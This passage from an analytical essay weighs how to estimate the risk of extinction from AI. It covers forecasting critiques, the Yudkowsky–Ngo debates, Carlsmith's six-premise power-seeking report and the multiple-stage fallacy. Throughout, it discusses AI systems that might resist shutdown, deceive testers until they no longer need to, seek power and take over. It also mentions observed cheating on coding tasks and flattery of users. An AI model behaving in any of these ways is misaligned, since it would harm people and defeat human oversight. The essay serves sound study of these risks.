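These numbers are so large partly because F and G answer different questions, and luck on ordinary events hides the small difference between them. If they answered the same questions, their scores would differ only on events with a true probability below 1%. About a thousand such events would then be enough to tell them apart under the Brier score, or about 100,000 questions in all. Nobody could collect a thousand events that resemble human extinction, although an insurer could collect that many rare events.

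Estimates also become much easier to check as the probabilities grow. If a hundred independent events each have a 10% chance, the probability that none happens is less than 1 in 30,000, so someone who habitually says 10% when the truth is 1% will soon be shown to be wrong. Irving's 50% would be large enough to check in this way, but the questions anyone could check are about something else.

Governments care about even small probabilities of extinction because so many people would die. With eight billion people alive, a 1% chance of extinction means 80 million expected deaths, and a 0.01% chance means 800,000. A cost-benefit analysis could favor very different policies for the two figures, and no forecasting record shows which one to use. If officials also count everyone who might ever be born, even a minute probability can outweigh every other concern. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to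 Pascal's wager, in which any chance of an infinite reward is reason enough to believe in God.

They also say that the logarithmic score encourages high estimates, because a forecaster who gives zero probability to something that happens receives an infinite penalty. This complaint is weaker. If a forecaster thinks the true chance is equally likely to be 0.1% or 10%, she gets the best expected score by saying about 5%, which is the average of the two and the figure she should use when deciding whether to buy insurance.

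### What Narayanan and Kapoor have added

They restated the argument in April 2025 in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. The essay adds a reason why even an accurate probability might not help. A government also needs to know what its policy would do, and experts may disagree about whether it would raise or lower the risk, as well as by how much. Banning open releases might keep a dangerous system away from terrorists, or it might leave a few companies with too much power and too little competition. Knowing that the risk is 5% doesn't help a government decide on a ban that could lower it to 4% or raise it to 6%.

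The essay also distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty. Early in 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was already either on course to hit or not, and further measurements settled the matter. The chance of a nuclear war in the next decade depends on decisions that nobody has made yet, so more measurement won't settle it. Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk speculative if its true level may be zero and research could establish whether it is. They put catastrophe from misaligned AI in this category, partly because they expect companies to catch bad behaviour early. For example, they expect that if a robot sent to fetch paperclips quickly stole them, its makers would shut it down long before anyone trusted it with something important.

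Yudkowsky would reply that a sufficiently capable system would behave well until it no longer had to. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem that testing and better tools can solve. Renaming the risk can't settle this disagreement. Astronomers responded to the asteroid's 2% estimate by measuring again, which suggests that a speculative risk can deserve a lot of attention. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend the equivalent for AI, including more research funding and closer monitoring of failures.

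By 2026 they were more cautious in opposing restrictions. The 2024 essay had told governments to reject policies that restrict AI development. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published in May 2026, accepts that precaution is sometimes warranted but asks for a stronger justification when a government acts before any harm has occurred, restricts people who wouldn't be responsible for it, or bypasses the normal legislative process. It treats American export controls on chips as a modest measure about which reasonable people can disagree, but prefers making society better at absorbing attacks. The essay deals mainly with criminals and hostile states misusing AI, so it doesn't withdraw the earlier argument about extinction. *At a glance*, their list of their most important work, still includes the 2024 essay. In a 2026 Persuasion interview, *Arvind Narayanan on Why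 AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan named existential threats among the "valid things to worry about" and said he was glad that people were researching them.

### Hickman's defence of the numbers

Molly Hickman replied to the original essay with *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* in August 2024. She was a technical product manager at Metaculus, a website that collects and scores forecasts, and had previously worked at the Forecasting Research Institute. She wrote in a personal capacity but had a professional interest in the value of forecasts.

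Hickman argues that people make claims about the future whether or not they use numbers, and that words are worse than numbers for making them. Narayanan and Kapoor unintentionally supply an example. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. They say that 15% is about a thousand times higher than they would accept for that label, and take the episode as a sign that people don't know how to interpret such figures. But if Khan had said only that she was a techno-optimist, nobody would have noticed that she meant something so different from what they mean by the term.

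A number also lets others examine how someone reasons. Hickman imagines a reader who puts the risk at one in a million, while she puts it at 10%. Both would worry more if an AI-assisted cyberattack shut down the American power grid for a day. The reader gives such an attack a 1% chance and would raise his estimate of the risk to one in a thousand if it happened. Hickman gives it an 80% chance and would raise hers only to 10.2%, so the different reactions show which of them expected the attack.

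Her figures for the reader contain a mistake. By the averaging rule that Carlsmith uses, an event with a 1% chance can multiply a coherent person's credence by at most a hundred, so the reader could reach no more than one in ten thousand. If he would go up to one in a thousand, he should have started at one in a hundred thousand or higher. The mistake, if anything, supports Hickman's case, because nobody could have found it if the reader had said only that he would be a lot more worried.

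She also denies that a forecaster needs a clear reference class. Her example is a Metaculus question on whether Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023. Forecasters put the chance at 34% on 15 December 2021, 45% on 28 January and 70% on 11 February, two days after Al Jazeera published an article headed "No, Russia Will Not Invade Ukraine". The invasion began on 24 February. This is a single example, which she chose knowing the outcome, and the forecasters were following a military crisis that changed from week to week. Still, a government would have learned more from the rising forecast than from the newspapers.

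Hickman suggests judging people who forecast extinction by how well they predict shorter-term developments in AI. Narayanan and Kapoor mostly agree that such records are useful, but warn that the questions often measure something narrow. For example, Metaculus forecasters gave a 96% chance that machines would match human intelligence before 2040, on a question that defined intelligence by graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Someone who predicted those exam results correctly has shown some understanding of how fast AI improves, and should be trusted more on that subject than a rival who is surprised by each new system. But their success is little evidence about whether people could keep control of a superintelligence.

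None of this gives the clinic a reason to accept the ban. A forecaster can state her estimate clearly, revise it consistently and publish her record, and the clinic might still reasonably reject it. Hickman doesn't seem to want ministers to base bans on a figure anyway. She writes that the exact distribution of p(doom) estimates matters less to ministers than spotting the events that might precede a catastrophe and deciding how much risk is unacceptable.

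### When ignorance cuts both ways

Readers of AI as Normal Technology raised a different objection in the comments. They asked how Narayanan and Kapoor could be confident that restricting AI development was unnecessary, and even likely to increase the risk of extinction, if nobody can estimate that risk. Narayanan and Kapoor had called for policies that would help even if the risk turned out to be negligible. One reader wondered why they didn't also call for policies that would help if it turned out to be high.

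Another objection adapts the essay's example of aliens. Suppose governments had very reliable but vague information that aliens would arrive in twenty years. They would have no reference class and hardly any theory of how aliens behave, but it would be absurd not to prepare. Whether AI is more like these aliens or like aliens predicted without evidence depends on how likely superintelligence is to arrive, and several companies are spending heavily to build it.

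Narayanan and Kapoor give a partial answer in a footnote to the 2024 essay. They decline to discuss reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk, because they hold that only people who want to restrict freedom have to prove their case. That is a defensible rule for deciding who has to produce evidence, but it isn't evidence that the risk is low. They also take on a burden of proof themselves when they say that restrictions would probably increase the risk. In 2025 they argue that keeping powerful AI in a few hands creates single points of failure. This may be right, but like Irving's 50%, it isn't based on any past cases of superintelligence.

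One commenter complained that people who stress uncertainty forget how much would be lost by stopping AI. The loss would be real, and some of it would be easier to predict than extinction. But people also have an interest in not being exposed to danger by companies they don't control, and they can reasonably reject a policy that allows it. The Irish Times' *'I told you so' will be too late* (2026) argues, without giving a probability, that slowing down is rational when risks are unknown, perhaps huge and hard to contain. It points out that governments already regulate banks, drug makers and nuclear power. Drug regulators, for instance, require a company to show that its product is safe before selling it. Whether AI companies should have to do the same depends partly on who should bear the risk of a mistake, which a better forecast wouldn't settle.

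Narayanan and Kapoor's argument therefore works well against a minister who defends a ban by quoting 10%. It has much less force against one who says that a system broke into another company's computers during testing, that its makers can't yet prevent this, and that nobody can recall the system once people have downloaded it. The clinic and the company can investigate and dispute each of these claims. They can also argue that the claims, even if true, don't show enough danger to justify the ban, and the minister would have to answer that with her own judgement.

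## Claims that surprise most people and look obvious to those who hold them

Many voters would think a minister had been influenced by films if he or she announced that a superintelligence would probably kill everyone. Yudkowsky thinks the reasoning behind the claim is close to common sense. In a conversation with Ngo on 14 September 2021, he said that reaching his conclusion "doesn't take intricate complicated exotic assumptions". People choose actions that they expect will get them what they want. He thinks a capable enough AI system will do the same, and that its goals will be incompatible with human survival.

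Most people are also surprised that an AI system built to sell shoes might stop people from switching it off, or that a perfect record in testing might be weak evidence of safety once the system is smarter than its testers. People who accept these claims often find them obvious once they have followed the argument. That could mean they have understood something, but false claims can also seem obvious to those who believe them.

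### What the feeling of obviousness is worth

Good theories often make a strange conclusion look inevitable. Santiago Ramón y Cajal, the Spanish anatomist who discovered that the brain consists of separate cells, was at first puzzled by nerve cells whose main body sits off to one side. He assumed that every signal had to pass through the cell body, so signals in these cells seemed to take a needless detour. When he dropped that assumption, he saw that the arrangement saved time, space and material. He wrote that such laws of economy "impose themselves with great force on the intellect". If an outsider had found it odd to explain the shape of nerve cells by economy, his surprise would have shown only that he had examined few of them.

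The feeling that a claim is obvious is weaker evidence for it the more often false claims produce the same feeling. Suppose someone gives a surprising claim a 10% probability, or odds of 1 to 9. She thinks true claims of this kind come to seem obvious to their holders 90% of the time. If false claims do so 30% of the time, the likelihood ratio is 3, and her odds rise to 3 to 9. If false claims do so only 3% of the time, the ratio is 30, and her odds rise to 30 to 9.

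| How often false claims seem obvious | Likelihood ratio | Resulting credence |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 10% |
| 30% | 3 | 25% |
| 10% | 9 | 50% |
| 3% | 30 | 77% |

Two people can disagree only about how often false claims seem obvious to those who hold them, and as a result one can think a claim is probably true while the other thinks it is probably false. Nobody has measured this rate, and it surely differs between subjects. Someone who checks a false claim in arithmetic rarely goes on finding it obvious, but a false claim about politics can seem obvious for a lifetime.

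Yudkowsky complained to Ngo that most people he argued with had never worked with a simple idea that keeps proving right in new cases. They had only met people who blame capitalism for everything wrong with the world, and they thought he was doing the same thing. He believes experience lets him tell an idea that keeps proving right from one that people merely apply to everything, so he would estimate that he rarely mistakes the second for the first. A listener has to use the error rate for people who believe they can tell the difference, which is probably higher.

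Outsiders' surprise is weak evidence for a similar reason. Someone who has never heard the argument will be surprised whether or not the claim is true. Continued surprise from someone who has studied the argument for a month is stronger evidence, but such people are harder to find.

### Who stays in the discussion

*My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence*, published by the forecaster Nuño Sempere in January 2023, argues that unconvinced people tend to drop out of the field. In his view, a small, intelligent community had spent a long time producing arguments about the danger from AI, and no community had put the same effort into finding arguments against it. He quoted a colleague from his forecasting group, Samotsvety, who said that someone whose first reaction is that the risk can't be above one in a million will probably work on something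 else rather than spend years as a dissident in the field. The colleague compared this to Christian apologetics, where many more people work full time on defending Christianity than on attacking it, so the defenders have an answer to every common objection and feel that they are winning.

Suppose a thousand people study an argument carefully, and 600 of them accept it if it is sound but only 50 if it is unsound. Those who accept it start a research group and the rest go home. In either case, a visitor to the group will find that everyone there accepts the argument, so their agreement gives her a likelihood ratio of 1. If she could count the people who went home, she would quickly know whether the argument was sound.

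Sempere also reports hearing believers say that each newcomer has a different reason for rejecting their view, and that they can persuade nearly all of them, but only one at a time. A believer with years of practice will win most of these conversations, since he never has to face all the objections together and nobody spends years improving any one of them.

The colleague admitted that the comparison has limits. Biologists who defended evolution against creationists also had long lists of ready answers, and they were right. Early supporters of any correct but unpopular theory would look much the same. So this kind of selection removes a reason to believe the claim but gives no reason to disbelieve it. It moves a person up the table, towards the 10% she started with but not below it.

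Sempere also worries about long arguments built from concepts that don't quite fit the world. His example is Georgism, the proposal to raise all government revenue from a tax on the value of land. A tax on income discourages work, but nobody can respond to a land tax by producing less land, so the tax seems to distort nobody's decisions. This argument has persuaded many people, but the tax requires estimating what each site would be worth without the building on it, and poor estimates may distort decisions.

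He suspects that arguments about AI have gaps of this sort. Many of those he absorbed came from imagining an ideal reasoner, or a much stronger version of a self-modifying program from the 1980s, and he isn't sure which worries apply to neural networks. He agrees that an AI system of unlimited power would be a great danger, but doubts that much follows from this about the systems of the next few decades, which may show the same faults in milder forms first.

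His own estimate was about 10%, and he thought estimates of 70% or 80% within our lifetimes were probably mistaken. He also admitted that he might have put himself in a position where other people's arguments could no longer persuade him. This matters because someone who can attribute any persuasive argument to selection can dismiss it without answering it.

### Ngo asks for a prediction

A theory that has predicted something unexpected is less likely to be wrong. In September 2021, Ngo spent most of an hour asking Yudkowsky for an example of such a prediction from expected utility theory. The theory describes an agent that weights each outcome by how much the agent wants it and each route to that outcome by how likely it is to work, then multiplies the two to decide where to spend its resources. If training produces AI systems that choose this way, they will have the reasons to seek resources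 and avoid shutdown that instrumental convergence describes.

Yudkowsky first cited the Apollo programme. Evolution had trained human ancestors to run around the savanna, and their descendants went to the Moon. Ngo said he wanted successful predictions, not evidence in general. Yudkowsky replied that these were rare, because people had usually already made the theory's predictions for shallower reasons. He compared the theory to evolutionary psychology, which predicts that people enjoy orgasms. Without evolution, people might just as well have enjoyed rolling down hills, though a critic may still call the prediction mere common sense.

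Yudkowsky then predicted that if developers train a large neural network until it solves many new kinds of problem, it will usually come to weigh outcomes and the routes to them, and multiply those weights, at least roughly. Ngo asked again for a prediction that had already succeeded. Yudkowsky predicted that people will want some things more than others, and that someone who can't make money one way because of a regulation will look for another way.

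Ngo wasn't satisfied, because he thought predictions that could fail were nearly the only reliable protection against overrating a theory that fits old data. Yudkowsky asked what novel prediction the notion of probability had ever made. Ngo mentioned applications of the central limit theorem, which explains why the sum of many small independent effects tends to follow a bell curve. Yudkowsky said that by that standard he could claim credit for every algorithm that uses expected utility, which seemed too easy to him.

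Yudkowsky's main defence was that we have only two examples of general problem-solving, natural selection and human beings, and have already seen what both can do. Someone lost in a forest without a tested theory of forests still guesses which way is north and walks, though with less confidence than if he had a map.

That is sensible advice for a person who is lost, but it doesn't help the others decide whether to follow him. Everyone in the debate already expected people to want some things more than others, so observing that they do gives a likelihood ratio of about 1 between their theories. The prediction about neural networks is more useful because people dispute it. But Yudkowsky hedged it with "by default, usually, roughly", and he didn't say how to check what weights a network was using.

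Yudkowsky also accused Ngo of asking for predictions selectively. Ngo had just asked for his biggest disagreement with an essay by Christiano on how fast AI would advance, and Yudkowsky wondered whether Ngo had thought to ask what detailed predictions the essay's theories had made. The complaint may be fair, but it weakens the case for Christiano's theories without strengthening the case for Yudkowsky's.

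In the same conversation, Yudkowsky and Ngo discussed a plausible argument that had left Yudkowsky with the wrong expectations. In 2008 he had concentrated on AI systems that improve themselves. By 2021 AI had advanced a long way without self-improvement, because companies used far more computing power. Yudkowsky maintained that his argument was correct about self-improving AI and that something else had happened first. Ngo replied that such an argument relies on the unstated premise that nothing else will make it less relevant, and Yudkowsky agreed. An argument can therefore be valid, and feel obvious for that reason, while the person who holds it is badly wrong about what happens next.

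In a later conversation, Ngo and Yudkowsky looked for a test on which they disagreed. Ngo asked whether Yudkowsky had predicted, between 2008 and 2015, what AI would be able to do before it reached general human ability. Yudkowsky answered "not especially that come to mind", and said that his view of the future didn't usually allow such predictions. Ngo then proposed a contest between GPT-3, then OpenAI's language model, and people at the 10th percentile of intelligence, in which both would study an economics textbook for a month and answer questions on it. Yudkowsky objected that GPT-3 hadn't learned from textbooks, and that answering such questions has little to do with doing science. He also didn't trust peer review enough to count a well-reviewed paper by an AI system. Each objection was reasonable, but as Ngo remarked, they made it harder to find a test. Current AI systems would easily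 win Ngo's contest, and Yudkowsky could still say that it misses the point.

### Wentworth's bacteria

When the September conversation appeared online, Wentworth made a prediction of the kind Ngo had wanted. He counted it as an advance prediction because he had seen no experimental results on it.

A bacterium needs energy, amino acids, fats for its outer membrane and other materials, and it can often turn one into another by several routes. Wentworth predicted that at any given time one could assign a value to each substance so that the cell suppresses every reaction whose inputs are worth more than its outputs. Suppose the cell can turn substance A into B without using energy, and can turn B back into A by using two units of energy. If the first reaction is running, B must be worth at least as much as A. If the second is running, A must be worth at least as much as B plus two units of energy.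 Both can't be true unless energy is worthless, so the cell shouldn't run both reactions at once. The same reasoning applies to a loop through fifty substances, where the wasted energy would be much harder to notice.

He extended this to resources an organism stores. Say a unit of fat is worth 10 in a famine and 2 otherwise, and an animal treats it as worth 4. The animal is acting as if the chance of famine were 25%, because 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 2 = 4. At that chance, if a unit of stored sugar is worth 6 in a famine and 2 otherwise, the animal should treat it as worth 3. If it treats the sugar as worth 5, it is acting as if the chance were 75%, and no single chance of famine fits both choices.

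Wentworth added that if the prediction failed, biologists had probably found an organism spending resources on something useful that they didn't yet understand. Shimi objected that this seemed to leave nothing that could refute the theory, and asked which observation would count against it so that people could look for it. Wentworth answered that the existence of a hidden benefit was also a prediction. If biologists examined the wasteful cell and found no such benefit, that would count very strongly against expected utility theory. Another reader compared this to a physicist who sees a heat engine apparently exceed the thermodynamic limit and looks for an unnoticed source of energy before giving up the theory.

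The physicist can reasonably do that because thermodynamics has succeeded so many times before. Someone testing a theory without such a record needs a clearer rule for when to stop looking, since a hidden benefit could always turn up later. A biologist could set one by listing growth conditions in advance and then disabling one of the two reactions. If the altered cells grew just as well under every condition on her list, the loop was probably pure waste.

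Nobody appears to have published a test of Wentworth's general prediction since 2021. The case of two opposing reactions was a safe prediction, and he called it obvious himself. Biochemistry textbooks call such loops futile cycles and describe how cells suppress them. Longer loops and stored resources would be a better test.

Even a complete success would leave most of the argument about AI untested. It would show that natural selection makes cells use resources efficiently, but a bacterium can do that without planning. Wentworth himself said that consistent values and planning towards an outcome can occur separately. Shimi thought the main difficulty with such an abstract theory was knowing where it applies. Addition is correct, but a litre of water mixed with a litre of alcohol makes less than two litres. Expected utility theory could likewise be correct mathematics and still describe trained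 AI systems poorly.

### Doing the homework

Yudkowsky told Ngo that he would need homework exercises to grasp the idea as Yudkowsky did. Yudkowsky said he didn't know how to prescribe them, but he suggested that Ngo take an agent whose choices seem to break the theory, work out how to drain money from it, and repeat this a few dozen times. For example, a man who prefers apples to pears, pears to plums and plums to apples will pay a cent for each swap and keep swapping until he is broke. Anyone can do this exercise and learn that inconsistent choosers are easy to exploit, but it doesn't show that training produces consistent ones, which was closer to what Ngo doubted.

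The reader who summed up the demand for homework as "Trust me" imagined Einstein refusing to explain a new theory because his listener hadn't done the exercises. The listener could reasonably move a little towards Einstein's view, but only as far as his record of being right justified. Scientists publish their work so that strangers can check it for mistakes.

Another commenter advised people with a good record and a strong sense of understanding to assume that they aren't crackpots, while granting that a crackpot would reason the same way. Ngo didn't object to this as advice to Yudkowsky, but he was asking what outsiders should believe when they don't have time to absorb and examine Yudkowsky's intuitions.

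### The complaint returns

The argument started again after Yudkowsky and Soares published their book. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complained that the pair explain data only after it arrives. They wrote that Yudkowsky and Soares had not foreseen today's language models or how easily developers would get them to behave in a friendly way, but then claimed that their theories had fitted these facts all along. Barnett and his colleagues have a stake in the matter, because they run an AI company and were answering critics who say that their work will destroy the world.

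In an online appendix, Yudkowsky and Soares list six kinds of misbehaviour by AI systems, including cheating on coding tasks and flattering users to an extreme degree. They say the list looks just as a theory of "alien drives" predicts. Barnett and colleagues reply that people cheat and flatter too, so a theory of "human drives" fits better. This is a good reply to the appendix, but Barnett and colleagues also chose their theory after seeing the list. They accept that AI systems behave in alien ways when given strange inputs designed to trip them up, but set this aside because they see no reason to think superintelligent systems will face such inputs.

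In another discussion of the same complaint, a commenter compared the two sides to people watching a fire spread towards a dog. The fire's spread has proved wrong everyone who said it would go out. It hasn't yet shown whether the people who expect the dog to die are right, or those who expect the fire to grow and somehow spare the dog, because both groups predict the same things until the end. The commenter concluded that the optimists' theory is as untested as the pessimists'. This is true of optimists who expected powerful AI systems with goals of their own, but it doesn't excuse a theory that would have fitted any behaviour.

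### Tests that don't depend on trust

An outsider can start by asking what observation would change a believer's mind. Yudkowsky told Ngo that he doesn't think people can get an AI system to make two strawberries that are identical down to their cells, and put them on a plate, without the world ending. He would be wrong if somebody did it and everyone survived, but the experiment requires the kind of system he thinks is too dangerous to build.

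An earlier and safer observation would be more useful, provided it bears on the theory. In the same conversation, Yudkowsky said he expected AI to kill everyone before self-driving cars were on the market, and two months later he downgraded this to a very tentative guess. Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several American cities. That counts against him, but his guess depended heavily on how slowly regulators approve things and hardly at all on how AI systems make choices. Sceptics should also say what would change their minds. Barnett and colleagues, who say that people rarely, if ever, catch AI systems plotting to kill everyone, could say how many such plots, by how capable a system, would be enough.

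Agreement between people is stronger evidence when they reached the claim separately. In the earlier example, where false claims seem obvious 30% of the time, one person's conviction had a likelihood ratio of 3. If a second person reaches the same claim without contact with the first, and their errors are independent, the ratio becomes 9 and the credence rises from 25% to 50%. If the second person learned the claim from the first and would have believed anything the first taught, the credence stays at 25%. Darwin and Wallace worked out natural selection on different continents, although both had read Malthus. For AI, Sempere wanted to know what impression engineers get from working with the most advanced systems. He said many of them may already have picked up the safety community's concerns, but thought someone could probably separate those concerns from the impressions that came from the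 work.

The most informative test would use cases that played no part in building the theory. Yudkowsky drew his cases from evolution and human beings, so the test could use bacteria or the next AI system. Before that system's training ends, Yudkowsky and Soares could list ways of misbehaving that no person would think of, and Barnett and colleagues could list the human vices they expect instead. A third party could keep both lists until the system had been in use for a year. Both sides would have to agree beforehand on how often each behaviour must occur and whether responses to deliberately hostile inputs count.

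## Whether splitting the argument into steps helps or misleads

Someone who finds the case for catastrophe too large to judge as a whole can split it into steps, estimate the probability of each and multiply the results. Carlsmith did this in 2021, and his report is still the best-known example for AI. Yudkowsky says he has never reasoned this way and advises others not to, because he thinks the method can make almost anything look improbable.

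### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) considered AI systems that are advanced, planning and strategically aware, which he called APS systems. These systems outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and they understand what they could do with power over people. Carlsmith gave each premise of his argument a probability, assuming the earlier premises were true.

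| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| By 2070, people can build APS systems at a bearable cost | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build ones that don't seek power in unintended ways than ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some of those in use seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
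| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

He was least sure about how hard it would be to build safe systems and whether a disaster would grow into a takeover. He expected it to be very hard to build an APS system that would not seek power under any circumstances. But developers only need one that behaves well in the circumstances it actually encounters, and he thought ordinary testing would expose many failures before release. A disaster costing $1 trillion would be about six times as costly as Hurricane Katrina, which is still far short of humans losing control.

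Carlsmith asked readers to treat his numbers as tentative. His result was about 1% when he used low values for every premise and about 40% when he used high ones. His central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. He would also have added a percentage point or two for catastrophes that don't fit the premises, such as one that starts when someone releases a system by accident.

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10%, without giving new figures for the premises. Besides the fear he expected to feel once such machines arrived, one possible reason appears in his answers to *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, a review by Soares. He says there that he has been thinking of raising the takeover premise, because AI systems able to do a trillion dollars' worth of damage may well be able to do much worse. Raising that premise alone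 from 40% to 78% would bring the product to 10%.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. He listed six stages that Trump had to pass and gave him a 50% chance of passing each, which multiplies to 1.6%. By March 2016 Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, while prediction market prices implied 74%. Yudkowsky used the case to illustrate what he called the multiple-stage fallacy.

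The most important mistake in the fallacy is forgetting that each stage's probability should assume the earlier stages have already happened. Suppose a jar contains a hundred marbles that are either all red or all blue, with equal probability. Each marble has a 50% chance of being red, so careless multiplication gives a 1.6% chance that six marbles are all red. But if the first is red, the rest must be too, so the right answer is 50%.

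Trump's stages were similarly linked, though less tightly. Suppose (the figures are invented) there was a 20% chance that he was a superb campaigner, with a 90% chance of passing each stage, and an 80% chance that he was a poor one, with a 40% chance of passing each. His chance of passing the first stage is then 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4, which is 50%, as Silver said. But his chance of passing all six is 11%, seven times what Silver's method gives. After four successes he is probably a superb campaigner, and his chance of passing the last two is 72%, close to the markets' estimate.

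*Multiple stage fallacy*, an entry on the reference site Arbital that calls the fallacy "purported", says Silver may have been right to give Trump a low chance in advance. His error was more likely to assume that Trump, even after passing four stages, would have only an even chance at each of the others. Yudkowsky thinks people make this error even when they know they should estimate each stage's chance as if the earlier stages had been passed, because imagining a surprise changes their minds much less than seeing it happen.

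People also leave out alternative routes to the same result, and they avoid extreme probabilities, especially if they have read about overconfidence. A cautious person might give 80% to a step that should get 98%. Over ten such steps, the result is 11% instead of 82%. A sceptic who wants a low answer can get one by adding steps.

The opposite mistakes happen too. *the multi stage fallacy and the 10 lock problem* (2016) discusses the claim that people often fail to multiply along a chain of independent events, and so overestimate the chance of reaching the end. A burglar with a 90% chance of opening each of ten unrelated locks will open all ten only 35% of the time. *disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* explains that listing alternative routes can also mislead. If someone thinks of ten independent ways for AI to cause a catastrophe and gives each a 7% chance when the right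 figure is 1%, she will put the total risk at 52% instead of 10%.

### Which outcome needs everything to go right

Soares thought Carlsmith's 5% came mostly from this fallacy. People who want to seem reasonably uncertain give each step a probability near 50%, so an argument with six steps comes out near 1.6% and one with three steps near 12.5%, whatever the subject. Carlsmith's answer lies between the two. Soares suspected he had the same habit, since his own quick estimates came to 77% with three steps and 69% with six.

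To guard against this, Carlsmith merged the six premises into three in an appendix, gave them 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. If having more steps had lowered his estimate, the shorter version should have given a higher one. But this is a weak check, because he admitted that he was used to thinking in six premises and had tried to keep his figures consistent.

The appendix also reverses the argument by listing ways for humanity to be fine, which gives a 95% chance of avoiding catastrophe. Soares replied that this is the same calculation, because survival still needs only one step to go right. He wanted Carlsmith to consider instead a list of things that must all go right if people are to survive. His example was at least twenty years to prepare, a technical problem that turns out to be pretty easy, and a competent research community that takes the problem seriously. A person who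 gave these 50%, 75% and 60% would put survival at 22.5%. Soares offered the figures as an illustration and said they weren't his own.

The same three beliefs can also produce Carlsmith's answer. If the conditions are independent, the chance that all of them fail is 50% × 25% × 40%, or 5%.

| Conditions that fail | Chance | If survival needs all three | If any one is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5% | Survival | Survival |
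| One | 45% | Catastrophe | Survival |
| Two | 27.5% | Catastrophe | Survival |
| All three | 5% | Catastrophe | Catastrophe |
| **Risk of catastrophe** | | **77.5%** | **5%** |

The whole difference comes from the 72.5% of cases in which some things go right and others go wrong. Multiplying down either list assumes that all of these cases end the same way. If a person instead thinks that one failure leads to catastrophe 20% of the time and two failures 70% of the time, the risk is 33%, whichever list she started from.

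Carlsmith objected to Soares's list on these grounds. He said that people might survive with less than twenty years to prepare, and that a mediocre research community might solve an easy version of the problem. He thought his own premises were harder to avoid, because nearly every story in which AI systems take over includes enormous damage and the loss of human control. He seems right about those two premises, but less so about the one on incentives, since somebody could build a dangerous system out of curiosity.

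Lifland, who also reviewed the report, worried that its framing, which asks how a catastrophe might happen, tends to make readers picture one AI system and judge whether it would take over. He compared the problem to a strategy board game, where a good player aims for positions from which she can expect to win. For AI, such a position would have safe systems in wide use and almost no chance that anyone will ever build a dangerous one. Readers who ask how the world could reach one have to consider every developer. If twenty companies each have an independent 95% chance of avoiding disaster, the chance that all of them avoid it is only 36%.

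Carlsmith replied that asking about good outcomes would bring in too many other issues, including the misuse of AI and dangers unrelated to AI. Lifland accepted that this would make the project harder, but he still thought that even someone who cares only about obvious catastrophes needs to know which situations are stable enough to prevent them.

### Bentham's Bulldog and five ways to be saved

The debate started again after Yudkowsky and Soares published their book in 2025. Bentham's Bulldog reached his 2.6% estimate by listing five things that might prevent a catastrophe. He gave each a probability, assuming the ones before it had failed.

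| What might prevent catastrophe | Chance that it does | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody builds superintelligent agents | 10% | 90% |
| Ordinary training makes them safe | 70% | 27% |
| Researchers find better methods that make them safe | 70% | 8.1% |
| A near miss frightens people into shutting AI down | 60% | 3.2% |
| The AI systems are unable to defeat humanity | 20% | 2.6% |

He also argued that even people who are pessimistic about every step should be less sure of the conclusion than Yudkowsky and Soares are. If things have a 90% chance of going wrong at each of five steps, the chance that they go wrong at all five is 59%. At 80% per step, it is 33%.

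Harms replied in *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* that Yudkowsky had named the multiple-stage fallacy ten years earlier. Bentham's Bulldog knew about the fallacy and denied committing it. He had explicitly assumed at each stage that the earlier safeguards had failed. He also thought the stages were less closely linked than those of Trump's candidacy, because a candidate who wins three stages will very likely win the rest, while people in a world with misaligned AI might still see the danger in time.

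Harms replied that intending to condition on the earlier stages doesn't mean one has done it well. He especially objected to Bentham's Bulldog's appeal to the outside view on each step. Suppose someone splits the next century into years and asks whether humanity will survive superintelligence in each of them. She knows nothing specific about 2093, so 99% seems a reasonable guess. A hundred such guesses give a 63% chance that everyone dies. This is a good warning against assigning probabilities to steps one hasn't thought about, although Bentham's Bulldog had given specific reasons for most of his figures.

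The failure of one safeguard should lower confidence in the next, but it is harder to say by how much. If ordinary training hasn't made AI systems safe, the problem is probably harder than Bentham's Bulldog expects, and better methods are less likely to arrive in time. If he lowered his figure for better methods from 70% to 40%, and his figure for a shutdown from 60% to 30%, his estimate of the risk would rise from 2.6% to 9%. He may already have allowed for this, but a reader can't tell from the figures alone.

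Harms also listed routes to disaster that the five stages miss. One power-hungry system might hold humanity hostage even if most others were safe, or people might lose control gradually as they compete to keep up with AI. Someone might also use an obedient system to commit an atrocity. Bentham's Bulldog had counted human misuse separately, at about 8%, so a person who hears only his 2.6% will underestimate how worried he is.

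In his reply, Harms attacked the second stage as a claim about one technique, training on human ratings of a system's answers. A commenter pointed out that Bentham's Bulldog had probably used the technique's name loosely to mean current safety methods generally. Harms agreed that he should have checked, and added a note that much of his case against that stage might fail.

### Finding the step that people disagree about

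Shapira had debated Bentham's Bulldog a few days before commenting on Harms's essay. He wrote that he had warned him about the multiple-stage fallacy but hadn't managed to pin down what was wrong with his stages, as Harms had. The name of a fallacy is little help with that, because the multiplication itself is always valid:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

If the final estimate is wrong, either one of the probabilities is wrong or the steps leave out a route to the outcome, and a critic still has to say which.

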